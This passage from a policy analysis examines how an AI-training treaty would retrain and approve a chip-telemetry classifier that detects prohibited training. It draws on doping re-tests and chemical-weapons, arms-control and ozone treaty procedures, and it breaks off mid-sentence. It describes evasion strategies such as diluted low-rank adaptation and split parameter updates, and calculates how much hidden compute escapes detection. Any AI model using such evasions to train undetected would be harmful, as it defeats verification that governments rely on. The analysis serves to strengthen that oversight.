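Governments that sign a treaty to prevent dangerous training presumably believe that L is large. They are more likely to misjudge r. Anyone who labels a flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us") in effect assumes that r is close to zero. The NSA lost exclusive use of one such flaw in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the agency. Other attackers soon used the tool that exploited this flaw in WannaCry, a worldwide outbreak of malicious software.

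Even a government with no plan to cheat might not report an evasion it had found. It could want to keep the evasion in reserve in case the treaty collapsed, or to look for signs of it in a rival's datacentres without warning the rival. The draft by Scher and colleagues would also discourage reporting, because it requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. If American officials reported an evasion, Chinese officials would have it before the classifier could detect it, and vice versa.

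A treaty could require governments to report evasions, but it would usually be impossible to prove when a government had learned of one. Shortening the time that evasions stay secret is more promising. If outside researchers have a 10% chance each month of finding and reporting a particular evasion, it will stay secret for ten months on average. If the chance is 50%, the average falls to two months. This makes evasions less valuable to hoard, so an active contest to find them might do more than a reporting requirement. Fast classifier updates also help, because they give rivals less time to exploit an evasion that an honest government has reported.

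### How much training fits into the delay

The compute that an operator can hide before an update takes effect is

C = N × F × u × (1 − p) × t,

where N is the number of chips, F is the peak speed of each, u is the share of that speed the training achieves, p is the share lost to the disguise, and t is the time in seconds. Suppose 10,000 H100-class chips all train in secret, each with a peak of 990 trillion operations a second and 40% utilisation. Without a disguise penalty, they perform 10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 = 3.96 × 10^18 FLOP a second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.9 days. With the slowdowns of 28.1% and 69.3% that Gargiulo and Kulp measured at the two ends of their range, it takes 4.1 and 9.5 days.

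The table shows how many times over the operator could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Time before an update takes effect | No slowdown | 28.1% slower | 69.3% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 30 days | 10 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 90 days | 31 | 22 | 9.5 |
| 1 year | 125 | 90 | 38 |

A 30-day wait therefore allows about 10^25 FLOP without a slowdown, about twice Scher and colleagues' estimate for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. But hidden compute accumulates from the day the operator begins to cheat. If an evasion goes unnoticed for six months and the update takes another 30 days, the total is about 70 times the limit. Most of that comes from the months before discovery, so earlier discovery would help far more than faster approval.

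The example assumes that every chip is used only for training, which would be hard to hide at a site that is supposed to be serving customers. If the operator used only a tenth of the capacity for training, it would need 29 days to reach the limit. But training could also be faster than in the example: with the 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation that Scher and colleagues assume, and call realistic but optimistic, all 10,000 chips would reach the limit in 28 hours.

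The slowdowns are even less certain, because they come from four models on a single H200. In a large training run, thousands of chips wait for one another at each step, so a disguise that delays one chip could delay them all. The two ends of the range also come from different strategies. The lowest slowdown, 28.1%, came from splitting up the parameter update, which Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier always caught. Diluted low-rank adaptation, the only strategy that often escaped their retrained classifier, slowed training by 33.8% to 69.3%, so the operator would need 4.4 to 9.5 days. Those times overstate the compute used, because the slowdown is measured in text processed per second, and low-rank adaptation needs fewer operations for the same text.

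Whether a month's delay is acceptable depends on the size of the site and on the treaty's limit. Reaching a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days without a slowdown takes about 970 chips, so a single site with fewer chips could not reach it before the update arrived. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the level in the former United States reporting rule, 10,000 chips would need 292 days to reach it.

The verifier can also restrict the chips while it waits. Under the draft, operators must switch off their chips if the technical body decides its methods can no longer rule out prohibited training, and the technical body can limit the speed of the chips or of the links between them. A shutdown would stop hidden training on the day someone reported the evasion, but it would stop honest work too, and a government might falsely report an evasion to close a rival's datacentres. The technical body should therefore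 reproduce an evasion before it orders a shutdown, which is practical because recording is fast. Limiting the links between chips would do less harm to honest operators, who can serve most customers without much traffic between machines.

### Re-testing old samples

A verifier could run an updated classifier on stored readings. Olympic officials have long done something similar with athletes' samples, which they store and retest when laboratory methods improve or an investigation turns up new information. The International Testing Agency (2023), which runs the Olympic programme, states that stored samples remain legally valid for up to ten years, up from eight under the earlier rules.

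Laboratories carried out 4,800 tests for the 2008 Beijing Games and later re-tested 1,053 stored samples. The disciplinary commission had handled 65 resulting cases by August 2017, according to German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. For the 2012 London Games, the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) reports 2,727 re-tested samples, 73 violations and 31 withdrawn medals. The violations amount to 2.7% of the re-tested samples, but that figure doesn't show how common doping was, because officials chose the samples by risk, based on the sport, the country and evidence from investigations.

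Most of the London cases involved anabolic steroids that left long-lasting traces, which a new test could detect. The test did not exist in 2012, but it worked on the old samples because officials had kept the samples as well as the results. Associated Press' *Medalist among 7 athletes caught doping in fresh tests* describes seven positives from the 2016 Games in Rio, most of them also due to better methods. These seven brought the total for Rio to ten by January 2026.

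Some of these discoveries came very late. In March 2026, the International Testing Agency (2026) announced another positive result from a weightlifter's sample dated 13 August 2016. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges CAS ADD decision disqualifying results of wrestler Soslan Daurov* describes a ruling, announced in October 2026, on another athlete from the same Games, which had ended more than ten years earlier.

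There is little evidence that re-testing deters anyone. The International Testing Agency (2026) has warned that athletes who dope "should never feel safe", and its report on London calls re-testing an additional layer of deterrence, but the agency gives no measurement to support either statement. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) had already re-tested some Beijing samples in 2009, yet there were still 73 violations in London three years later. The much lower count for Rio might reflect deterrence, better tests that caught more athletes during the Games, or a different choice of samples to re-test.

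### What the verifier would have to keep

Anti-doping laboratories could use a new test because they had the original material, and a verifier would need the original readings for the same reason. Rahman and Tajdari calculated the features they added later from the same nine signals as the original ones. A verifier with old recordings of those signals could therefore calculate the new features for past years, which would be impossible from the old classifier's scores alone.

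The storage needed depends on the signal. The next table assumes four bytes for each reading from the chip, two bytes for each sample of the supply current, and no compression.

| What the verifier keeps | One chip for a day | 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine chip readings, once a second | 3 megabytes | 11 terabytes |
| Supply current, 38,000 samples a second | 6.6 gigabytes | 24,000 terabytes |
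| Supply current, 9.8 million samples a second | 1.7 terabytes | 6.2 million terabytes |

The chip readings would take little storage, but storing every current sample would be impractical. Gargiulo and Kulp found that keeping only one current sample in 256 reduced accuracy on honest work only slightly, from 96.6% to 94.6%. But a recording at the lower rate contains nothing above about 19 kHz, so it lacks the higher-frequency noise that their rule for brief dips in the current uses to exclude idle chips. A verifier that thins its recordings has to decide what to discard before it knows what a future test will need. It could instead keep full-rate recordings of short, randomly chosen periods, and a training run lasting weeks would still appear in many of them.

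The verifier must also be able to show that nobody has altered the archive. Rahman and Tajdari want hardware that stops an operator from forging the readings, a signature on each message from a key built into the hardware, and a one-time number so that the operator can't replay old readings from innocent work. For storage, the verifier could add a chain of digests:

d_k = H(d_(k−1), record_k).

Here H is a function that turns any input into a short code, which changes completely if any part of the input does. Each digest d_k depends on the current record and the previous digest. If both governments note the latest digest every day, neither can later change an old record without causing a mismatch. The archive could then stay in the operator's country. The operator could still destroy it, so the treaty would have to treat missing records as serious in themselves.

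Re-scoring a year of readings from 10,000 chips would produce about 320 million false flags at the false-alarm rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured. A new version of the classifier might do worse on old recordings if its developers had tested it only on newer chips and software. The anti-doping programme avoids a similar problem by choosing its samples. A verifier could search only for the newly discovered evasion and start with sites where other evidence points to cheating.

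To interpret an old flag, the verifier would also need to know what the operator claimed to be running at the time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every workload with its user, chip type, time, model and data. The companies would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it. If the log listed customer inference for a period when the new classifier detected training, inspectors could ask about the mismatch. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error in such summaries to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If an operator used that margin to hide 600 of 10,000 chips, the hidden chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in 49 days.

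A large archive of signals would be valuable to spies. Gargiulo and Kulp point to studies that used physical signals to recover the structure and parameters of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. Rahman and Tajdari's slow chip readings probably reveal much less, but they are also weaker evidence. The risk grows with time, because better signal analysis that helps a verifier find hidden training in an old recording could also help a spy extract secrets from it. Keeping the archive in the operator's country and letting only jointly approved programs read it would reduce this risk but not remove it.

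For this reason, ten years may be too long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers who kept to 10^24 FLOP would match the capability of a secret 10^25 FLOP run after about two years, and discovering the run would then matter less. If the treaty also stopped research into better algorithms, as their draft would, the cheater's lead would last longer and the verifier would have reason to keep its records longer.

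### When the model already exists

The training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP described earlier would occupy the 10,000 chips for 105 days. If the verifier learned of the evasion in the first month and had an update in the second, the old recordings could expose the run several weeks before it finished. A run of just over 10^24 FLOP would finish in three days, before most of these sources had produced a first report.

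The IOC can withdraw a medal and award it to someone else, but the parties to a treaty may be unable to recover a trained model, because its owner can copy the file to computers that inspectors don't know about. The draft treaty allows the other parties to impose sanctions, demand that the violator give up its chips and, as a last resort, disable its datacentres by force. Those measures could prevent the next training run, but the finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it did to train, and no inspection can prove that every copy is gone.

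## How have treaties changed technical rules without being renegotiated?

Many treaties let their parties change technical rules without ratifying a new text. A standing body adopts the change, and it takes effect unless enough states object in time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has such a procedure for its annexes and a lighter one for the reference data that inspectors use to identify chemicals. Both have worked between governments that accuse each other of cheating, but both are slow. Adding a family of nerve agents to the convention's lists took 600 days. A recent batch of reference data was released nine months after experts approved it. In that time, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example could reach the draft AI treaty's training limit about 97 times.

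### Amendments and simplified changes

An amendment can change what states have promised, so governments that vote for one usually have to get it ratified at home. The Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to amend. Under *Article XV Amendments*, a state sends its proposed amendment to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention. If a third of the parties declare their support within 30 days, all parties meet in a special conference. The amendment passes if a majority of all parties vote for it and none vote against it. It takes effect for all parties 30 days after every state that voted for it has ratified it.

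A single state can therefore veto any amendment. While the convention was still a draft, de Guttry (1991), in *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, concluded that this veto made the text virtually impossible to amend, but the negotiators kept the rule. The changes listed at the front of OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* all concern the annexes.

Under this rule, only the states that vote for an amendment have to ratify it, but the amendment binds all parties, including those that abstained or stayed away. The United States Senate closed this gap for its own country when it consented to the convention in 1997, by requiring an American representative to attend every amendment conference and vote either for or against.

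The simplified procedure covers the annexes, which contain the lists of chemicals and the detailed inspection rules. According to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, a United States government commentary, the annexes have the same legal force as the articles. They are easier to change only because the negotiators gave them a different procedure. De Guttry thought a simplified procedure was essential because advances in chemical research would otherwise make the rules outdated. But it departs from the traditional principle that changing a treaty requires every party's consent. A state that can't accept a change may have no remedy except to withdraw.

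### Article XV step by step

A proposal qualifies for the simplified procedure if it concerns an annex and is purely administrative or technical. Changes to the Annex on Chemicals, which contains the lists, always qualify. The procedure has six steps:

1. A state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who promptly passes it to all the other states.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General reports on what it would mean for the convention.
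3. Within 90 days of receipt, the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends that the parties adopt or reject it. These 90 days include the 60 in the previous step.
4. Every party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the Council's recommendation stands.
5. If even one party objects, the decision goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year.
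6. An approved change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses a different period.

Without an objection, the process takes at most 90 + 90 + 180 = 360 days, plus the time notification takes. If a state objects, the change waits for the next Conference, where the parties first seek consensus. If they don't reach it within 24 hours, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. A lone objector can therefore delay a change by many months but can't block it if two thirds vote for it.

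The negotiators made the procedure stricter as they drafted it. The 1991 draft left blank how many objections would send a proposal to the Conference, and the final text set the number at one. The final text also extended the time states had to prepare for an approved change from 60 days to 180.

They excluded some parts of the annexes from the procedure, so the parties can change those parts only by a full amendment. One is the set of rules for challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a site at short notice because another state suspects a violation. The others are the definitions used only for such inspections and two sections on secrecy, which cover the general handling of confidential information and the protection of sensitive installations during inspections. All of these parts concern how much access foreign inspectors may have to a country's secrets.

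States may disagree about whether a proposal is technical. Article XV leaves that question to the same Conference vote as the proposal itself, so two thirds of the parties can settle both.

The parties used the procedure for two small changes before using it for the nerve agents. In 1999 they let laboratories send each other up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in medical tests, without the usual 30 days' notice. The text was short but still needed a correction, which took effect in March 2000. In 2005 they allowed states that had joined late to convert old chemical weapons factories to peaceful use, which helped Libya turn one into a medicines plant.

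### Six hundred days for Novichok

The convention's lists are called schedules. Schedule 1 covers the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as weapons, along with their key ingredients, and countries face the strictest duties to declare stocks of these and accept inspections. Until 2020 it did not include the Novichoks, a class of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into them in 2011 but found no information they could verify.

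In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The British government blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed which chemical the attacker had used. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), by a former OPCW policy officer, describes the political process that followed.

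| Date | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose two families of chemicals for Schedule 1 | 0 |
| 14 December 2018 | The Director-General reports on the proposal | 59 |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends adoption | 90 |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects | 175 |
| 27 November 2019 | The Conference adopts the change | 407 |
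| 7 June 2020 | The change takes effect | 600 |

Each step took nearly all the time allowed. The Director-General reported a day before the deadline, the Council decided on the last possible day, and Russia objected five days before its time ran out. Without an objection, the change could have taken effect in October 2019. The objection delayed it by about 240 days, most of them spent waiting for the annual Conference.

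The proposal came seven months after the attack. In April 2018 Guatemala asked whether the attack might lead to a change under Article XV, Italy called for action, and Russia itself wanted the Director-General to draft the change. But only a state can start the procedure, which Kelle notes the governments calling for a draft did not fully appreciate. An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by letting its technical body propose updates.

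Russia had also made a proposal in November 2018, with five elements in a single package. The OPCW's staff judged that one of the five didn't meet the criteria for Schedule 1, and the Council voted to reject the package. Burundi objected to the rejection on the same day that Russia objected to the Western proposal, so the Conference had to deal with both. By then Russia had modified its package, and the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, "under a single gavel stroke" in Kelle's words. According to Costanzi Research, the changes added carbamates, another class of nerve agent, as well as Novichoks. The power to delay decisions by objecting probably helped Russia get its own proposal adopted.

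States reached the agreement while bitterly accusing one another of using chemical weapons, and Kelle calls it a "temporary island of cooperation." It's encouraging that the procedure worked despite those accusations. Its voting rule may have helped, because Russia knew that two thirds of the Conference could outvote it.

But a list is always incomplete. In August 2020, about two months after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but wasn't on the list. Similarly, an operator could evade a classifier fitted to a list of known evasions by combining two of them.

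The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, so any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for permitted uses and holds it in types and amounts that suit those uses. The schedules only determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Novichoks were therefore illegal as weapons during the 600 days, even though the schedules didn't list them. This is a large part of why states could leave the lists to a simplified procedure. An AI treaty could do the same by defining the forbidden training in its articles and using the classifier only to find it. A forbidden run would then be a violation even if the classifier had labelled it as permitted.

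### The database that inspectors carry

To recognise a listed chemical, inspectors use instruments such as a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules into electrically charged fragments and records how many there are of each mass. They compare the resulting pattern, called a spectrum, with reference spectra in the OPCW Central Analytical Database. Updates to the database go through a mechanism that the Council and the Conference agreed on in 1997, and need neither ratification nor the Article XV procedure.

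New data start with a laboratory that has measured a chemical. OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data to Be Included* (2024) describes how outside experts, known as the Validation Group, then check the measurement:

- At least three experts in the technique review the data against published criteria and give written comments.
- They mark each entry as accepted, accepted with minor corrections, postponed or rejected, and must agree on the result.
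- A mass spectrum must come with a second measurement, of how long the substance takes to pass through a standard column, if the laboratory can make one.
- The group sends the entries that pass to the Director-General, who asks the Executive Council to approve them.

The experts come from countries with very poor relations. In April 2026 an American chaired the group, a Russian coordinated the work on mass spectra, and Germans coordinated two other techniques, according to OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-First Meeting of the Validation Group* (2026). Governments nominate the members, who must be recognised experts in analytical chemistry. Fellow specialists had elected the Russian coordinator a year earlier, according to OPCW's *Report of the Fifty-Ninth Meeting of the Validation Group* (2025). In 2026 the group reviewed about 100 entries that it had postponed at earlier meetings and rejected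 most of them on technical grounds.

Governments review proposed entries after the experts do. Under OPCW's *Lists of Newly Validated Data on Non-Scheduled Chemicals* (2025), the Director-General must send the entries to all parties at least 30 days before the Council meets. Any state can request the data and raise concerns before the session. According to OPCW, no state did so for the batch that the Council approved on 8 July 2025, and the Council's decision lets states raise concerns later as well. Proposals to remove old entries also go to the Council, as in OPCW's *Lists of Approved Data Recommended for Removal* (2025). OPCW staff can correct misprints and other small errors without asking anyone.

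The Validation Group had finished checking that batch on 10 April 2025, and governments took 89 days to approve it. OPCW (2026) announced the new version of the database on 19 January, 195 days after the approval, so political consent was the shorter part of the delay. Some entries had passed the experts in September 2024 and waited 16 months in all. The version numbers suggest that the OPCW issues about one release a year, which makes entries wait however quickly governments agree. An AI treaty could save months by installing each new version as soon as it passed its tests.

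The Novichok entries took longer still. The Council approved them in March 2021, and the OPCW released them in June, a year after the change to Schedule 1 and more than three years after the attack in Salisbury (OPCW, 2021). The laboratories still identified the poison in 2018 because they could analyse it without a database entry. Inspectors using a portable instrument on site have less expertise to draw on and depend more on the stored pattern.

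Inspectors can't always use an entry that the Council has approved. The database also covers some chemicals outside the schedules, such as substances left behind when a nerve agent breaks down, and harmless ones that an instrument might mistake for a listed chemical. The team can use these entries during an inspection only if the inspected state agrees. A selection program lets the team use only part of the database. Requiring consent gives the state some control over what inspectors may learn at a chemical plant, but it also lets a state with something to hide refuse data that could reveal traces of a weapon.

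If an AI treaty copied this rule, the operator's government could reject the part of a classifier that detects the newest evasion. A verifier could perhaps let a government refuse entries that only help to clear permitted work, since the operator would only get more false alarms.

### Block, opt out or lose the vote

In some other treaties, a single objection blocks a technical change for everyone. Others exempt only the objector, or let the majority bind it despite its objection.

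Under New START, either the United States or Russia could block a change to the technical rules. The treaty's protocol set out how the two countries would count, report and inspect their missiles and bombers. They could change the protocol through a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, as long as the change didn't affect "substantive rights or obligations". Anything else needed an amendment and ratification. In practice, both sides also had to agree on whether a change was substantive. The commission was meant to hold at least two sessions a year, but the last took place in October 2021. Russia postponed the next one in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. New START expired on 5 February 2026.

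The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It limits which types of sensor the aircraft may carry and how much detail those sensors may show, which for cameras is 30 centimetres on the ground. The negotiators expected the technology to improve, so they gave a commission of all the parties the power to update the types and capabilities of sensors, and specified that such updates are not amendments. The commission later used its powers to let states replace film cameras with digital ones. But it works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, and states can also dispute whether a particular aircraft meets the rules. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

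The parties to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten the timetable for phasing out a chemical by making an "adjustment", which binds even states that voted against it. They must first try to reach consensus. As a last resort, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the treaty's depositary sends it to the parties. In September 2007, for example, the parties moved up the phase-out dates for HCFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, and the new dates became binding in May 2008.

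Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment. When the parties decided in 2016 to restrict HFCs, the gases that had replaced HCFCs, each country had to ratify the change, and the United States did so only in 2022. The parties can change how strict a restriction is much more easily than what it covers. An AI treaty with the same rules could let parties lower a compute threshold without ratification, but require ratification to ban a new kind of work, such as the large-scale generation of training data.

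The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers such things as lifeboats, fire protection and radio, lets governments opt out of changes to its technical rules. Under its 1960 version, a change took effect only after two thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. Governments were slow to send in their acceptances, and none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever came into force. Under the 1974 version, a change to the technical chapters must first be adopted by two thirds of the parties voting in a safety committee. Each government is then treated as having accepted it unless it objects within a set period, normally two years and never less than one, a procedure called tacit acceptance. The change fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise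 it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every party except the objectors.

| Route | Who decides | What an objection does | Time needed | Off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons: amendment | A majority of all parties, followed by ratification | One vote against defeats it | No upper limit | Nothing |
| Chemical weapons: simplified change | Executive Council, if no party objects | Moves the decision to the Conference, where two thirds can adopt | About 360 days; 600 for Novichok | The articles, challenge inspections, two sections on secrecy |
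| Chemical weapons: inspectors' database | Experts, then the Executive Council | The Council considers it | 9 to 16 months in the latest release | Using data on unlisted chemicals without the inspected state's consent |
| New START: commission | Both parties | Blocks the change | Not fixed | Substantive rights and obligations |
| Open Skies: sensor updates | All parties, by consensus | Blocks the change | Not fixed | Changes outside a list of named subjects |
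| Montreal Protocol: adjustment | All parties, with a two-thirds vote as a last resort | Nothing, if the vote succeeds | About a year, including six months' notice | New substances |
| SOLAS: tacit acceptance | Two thirds of the parties voting | Exempts the objector; enough objections defeat the change | Usually 18 to 30 months after adoption | The articles and the general chapter |

Opting out suits shipping better than arms control. A government that rejects a new lifeboat rule mainly affects its own ships, and foreign ports may still put pressure on their owners. If governments could reject a classifier update, those most eager to keep the old version in their datacentres would be the ones using the evasion that the update detects. The SOLAS tonnage rule would also work badly for AI. If objections counted in proportion to a country's share of the world's AI chips, a country with more than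 half of them could veto every update alone.

An Article XV vote or a Montreal adjustment would prevent such vetoes, but only in a treaty with many parties. In a treaty between the United States and China alone, a two-thirds majority would require both states, so either could block a change. They would face the same problem as New START, whose commission could do nothing once one side stopped attending.

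### How much a legislature can hand over

A decision by a treaty's parties can bind a country internationally without being enforceable in its courts. The main American case is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a dispute over methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. decided it in 2006. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and importing methyl bromide from 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree on later. In 2004 the parties agreed on amounts for each country and on conditions, including a requirement that countries take their existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then issued a rule for American companies. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued because it thought the rule allowed more new production than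 the parties' decisions did.

The court rejected the challenge, holding that the decisions were international political commitments and not law that an American court could enforce. The Senate had consented to the protocol, and Congress had passed a statute to carry it out, but neither had approved the later decisions. If these became law automatically, an international body could in effect legislate for the United States or amend a treaty without the Senate. The court thought this would raise serious constitutional problems, so it read the statute to avoid them.

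The ruling has limited reach. It concerned decisions about how to carry out an exemption, which the protocol's text doesn't call binding. The text does say that adjustments are binding, and Congress had already included them in the Clean Air Act, which defines the Montreal Protocol as "including adjustments adopted by Parties thereto". The ruling also comes from a court below the Supreme Court, and other countries have different rules on what a parliament may delegate.

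For a workload classifier, the effect would depend on what an update required of an American company. If the verifier only refitted a program that reads the same signals as before, the company would have nothing new to do, so a court would have little to enforce. If the update needed an extra sensor, or gave inspectors a new reason to enter a building, the company could argue that no American law obliged it to cooperate. Congress could prevent this by writing the update procedure into the statute that implements the treaty and having an American agency adopt each new version as a domestic rule. But making such a rule usually involves public notice and comment, which takes months and would be awkward for an update that describes a secret method of evasion.

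### Where a retrained classifier would fit

The inspectors' database seems the closest precedent for retraining a classifier. In both cases, experts add examples to a tool that detects violations without changing what the treaty prohibits. The comparison works best for a detector trained only on declared work, because inspectors add a recording of each new kind of inference much as a chemist adds a spectrum to the database.

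This procedure works less well for a classifier that separates training from inference. Adding a spectrum for one nerve agent to the database leaves the other spectra unchanged, but refitting a classifier can change its results for every workload. In Kimpson's tests, the version retrained on evasions flagged all the prompt processing, which reviewers would have missed if they had checked only the new recordings. Another laboratory can also confirm that a spectrum is correct by measuring it again, whereas a decision threshold has no single correct value because setting it means trading missed violations against false alarms.

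A government could therefore argue that a retrained classifier resembles a change to the schedules. Adding Novichoks left the ban as it was but required states to make new declarations and open new sites to inspection. A government whose datacentres began to set off alarms after an update would probably go further and call the change "substantive", in the language of New START. If an alarm entitled inspectors to enter a site, the update would affect access to that country's secrets, a subject that the chemical weapons negotiators kept out of their simplified procedure.

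The best answer to this argument is to have states ratify a performance standard consisting of a detection rate and a false-alarm rate that every version must meet in agreed tests. A refitted classifier that met the standard would then expose operators to no more false alarms than their governments had accepted. The treaty could also follow Open Skies and specify that such updates aren't amendments, which leaves less room for argument than a general word like "technical". New types of sensor and changes to the required rates could go through a procedure like Article XV.

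That answer is mostly right, but a single rate for all operators can hide a shift between countries. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of chips and a classifier flags 3% of the permitted windows in each. After an update, it flags 1% in one country and 5% in the other, because their companies use different serving software. The overall rate is still 3%, so the new version meets the standard. But the second country now has five times as many false alarms as the first, and good reason to argue that the update is more than technical. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, two thirds of the Conference could overrule that objection. In a treaty with only two parties, there would be no majority to overrule it.

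## Who would approve a retrained classifier, and what if a party objects?

When a treaty has only two parties, either one can usually block a decision. The parties should therefore agree at the start which changes to a classifier need no further decision by governments. They could fix its purpose, permitted sensors, performance standard and test procedure, and let the technical body change everything else. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives the technical body more freedom, but lets the United States or China veto anything it decides. Under those rules, a single veto could leave both countries using a classifier with a known gap, or perhaps force them to switch off their chips. The governments could avoid joint approval by sharing only the sensor readings and running their own classifiers, but then neither would have to accept the other's alarms.

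### What to fix and what to delegate

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 separates fixed rules from adjustable ones. Its protocol specifies the monitoring network down to the number of stations, such as 50 primary seismic stations and 60 that record very low-frequency sound (CTBTO, 2023). The detailed criteria for screening out earthquakes and other harmless events are in an operational manual, which isn't part of the treaty. Staff at the CTBTO, the organisation responsible for the treaty's verification, can change the manual with the approval of an executive council.

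A treaty on AI training could divide the parts of a workload classifier in a similar way:

| Part | Where the parties set it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose: which training the classifier should detect | Treaty text | Governments, with ratification |
| What inspectors may do after an alarm | Treaty text | Governments, with ratification |
| Permitted sensors: type, position, sampling rate, storage time | Protocol | Governments, by a simplified procedure |
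| Performance standard and test procedure | Protocol | Governments, by a simplified procedure |
| Features, fitted parameters, time windows, alarm rule | Technical manual | Technical body |
| Decision threshold | Technical manual, within a band | Technical body |

The limit on false alarms should apply to each country separately. The update in the earlier example, which left the overall rate at 3% but raised it to 5% in one country, would then fail the test, so that country's government wouldn't need a veto to stop it.

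The treaty should define the band for the decision threshold by detection and false-alarm rates rather than by scores, because the same threshold can give different rates after a refit. Suppose every version must detect at least 90% of the training in the agreed tests and flag at most 3% of permitted windows. If a threshold of 0.60 gives rates of 93% and 2.8%, and a threshold of 0.70 gives 90% and 1.6%, the technical body may choose any threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. It might use 0.60 while it investigates a report of cheating and return to 0.70 afterwards.

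### Why permission to retrain isn't enough

The clause should cover any change to the software that processes the permitted signals. A clause that allowed only retraining would rule out some repairs that worked in 2026, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's rule about dips in the current and the new features that Rahman and Tajdari added. If an evader places training across the boundary between two time windows, the obvious repair is to change the windows. The technical body might also need to return to an older version after a bad update.

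The clause should also require the labels to follow the definitions in the treaty text. Otherwise engineers could extend the ban by relabelling permitted work as prohibited and retraining the classifier.

New sensors and faster sampling rates raise a different problem, because they change what foreigners can learn about a site. A verifier might need only new recording equipment to go from 38,000 current samples a second to 9.8 million, but the recordings could reveal much more about the operator's models.

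The Open Skies Treaty, in the text kept by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, limited the types of sensors on an aircraft, the detail they could record and the number of cameras. It also required sensor covers that crews could remove only from outside the aircraft, which prevented recording on the way to and from the observation flight. Parties could not use infrared sensors until the end of the third year after the year in which the treaty entered into force. A party could install a different sensor of a permitted type after 90 days' notice and a joint certification, but proposals for a new type went to the treaty's commission.

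That commission was slow. Its working group began to study digital cameras in 2006, according to Security and Human Rights Monitor's *Open Skies in turbulence* (2023). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017) dates the certification of a Russian aircraft with digital equipment to 2014. An AI treaty could avoid some of this delay by listing in advance sensors that the verifier doesn't yet need and the conditions under which it may start using them.

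### How the draft agreement handles updates

Scher and colleagues delegate much more. Their technical body determines and updates the methods for checking how chips are used. The draft mentions power, heat and network measurements, cameras, on-chip mechanisms and the re-running of declared work, but it doesn't limit the technical body to these. Adding a new sensor would therefore not require an amendment, which is needed only for fundamental changes to the purpose of an article or to the governance structure. The draft sets no detection or false-alarm rate, and the technical body judges whether its methods provide "sufficient assurance".

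A government can protect itself against misuse of these powers by using its veto. The United States and China decide by consensus on the Executive Council, and each can also veto any decision of the technical body. The draft doesn't require a member to give reasons for a veto or to cast it by a deadline. It is also unclear whether a change takes effect if no member responds. One article has the technical body's Director-General "propose" changes to technical protocols, which suggests that they need approval, while others let the technical body make the changes subject to a veto. The commentary favours the second reading, since it praises the structure for allowing rapid decisions.

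This combination of wide powers and a general veto may cause more disputes than a narrower arrangement would. If the treaty does not limit false alarms or fix the list of sensors, a government has good reason to examine every refit as a possible threat. If it did both, governments could more safely give up the veto over routine updates.

The draft includes an emergency power that lets the Director-General immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This power doesn't cover verification methods, although a newly discovered way to evade them seems as urgent as the cases it does cover.

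### A deadlock under these rules

Suppose the technical body's red team finds an evasion that the current classifier detects only 6% of the time, as in the worst case of Rahman and Tajdari's contest. Engineers produce a version that catches it, but the new version also flags more permitted work in Chinese datacentres, and China vetoes it. (The United States could just as easily be the one to object.) Events might then go as follows:

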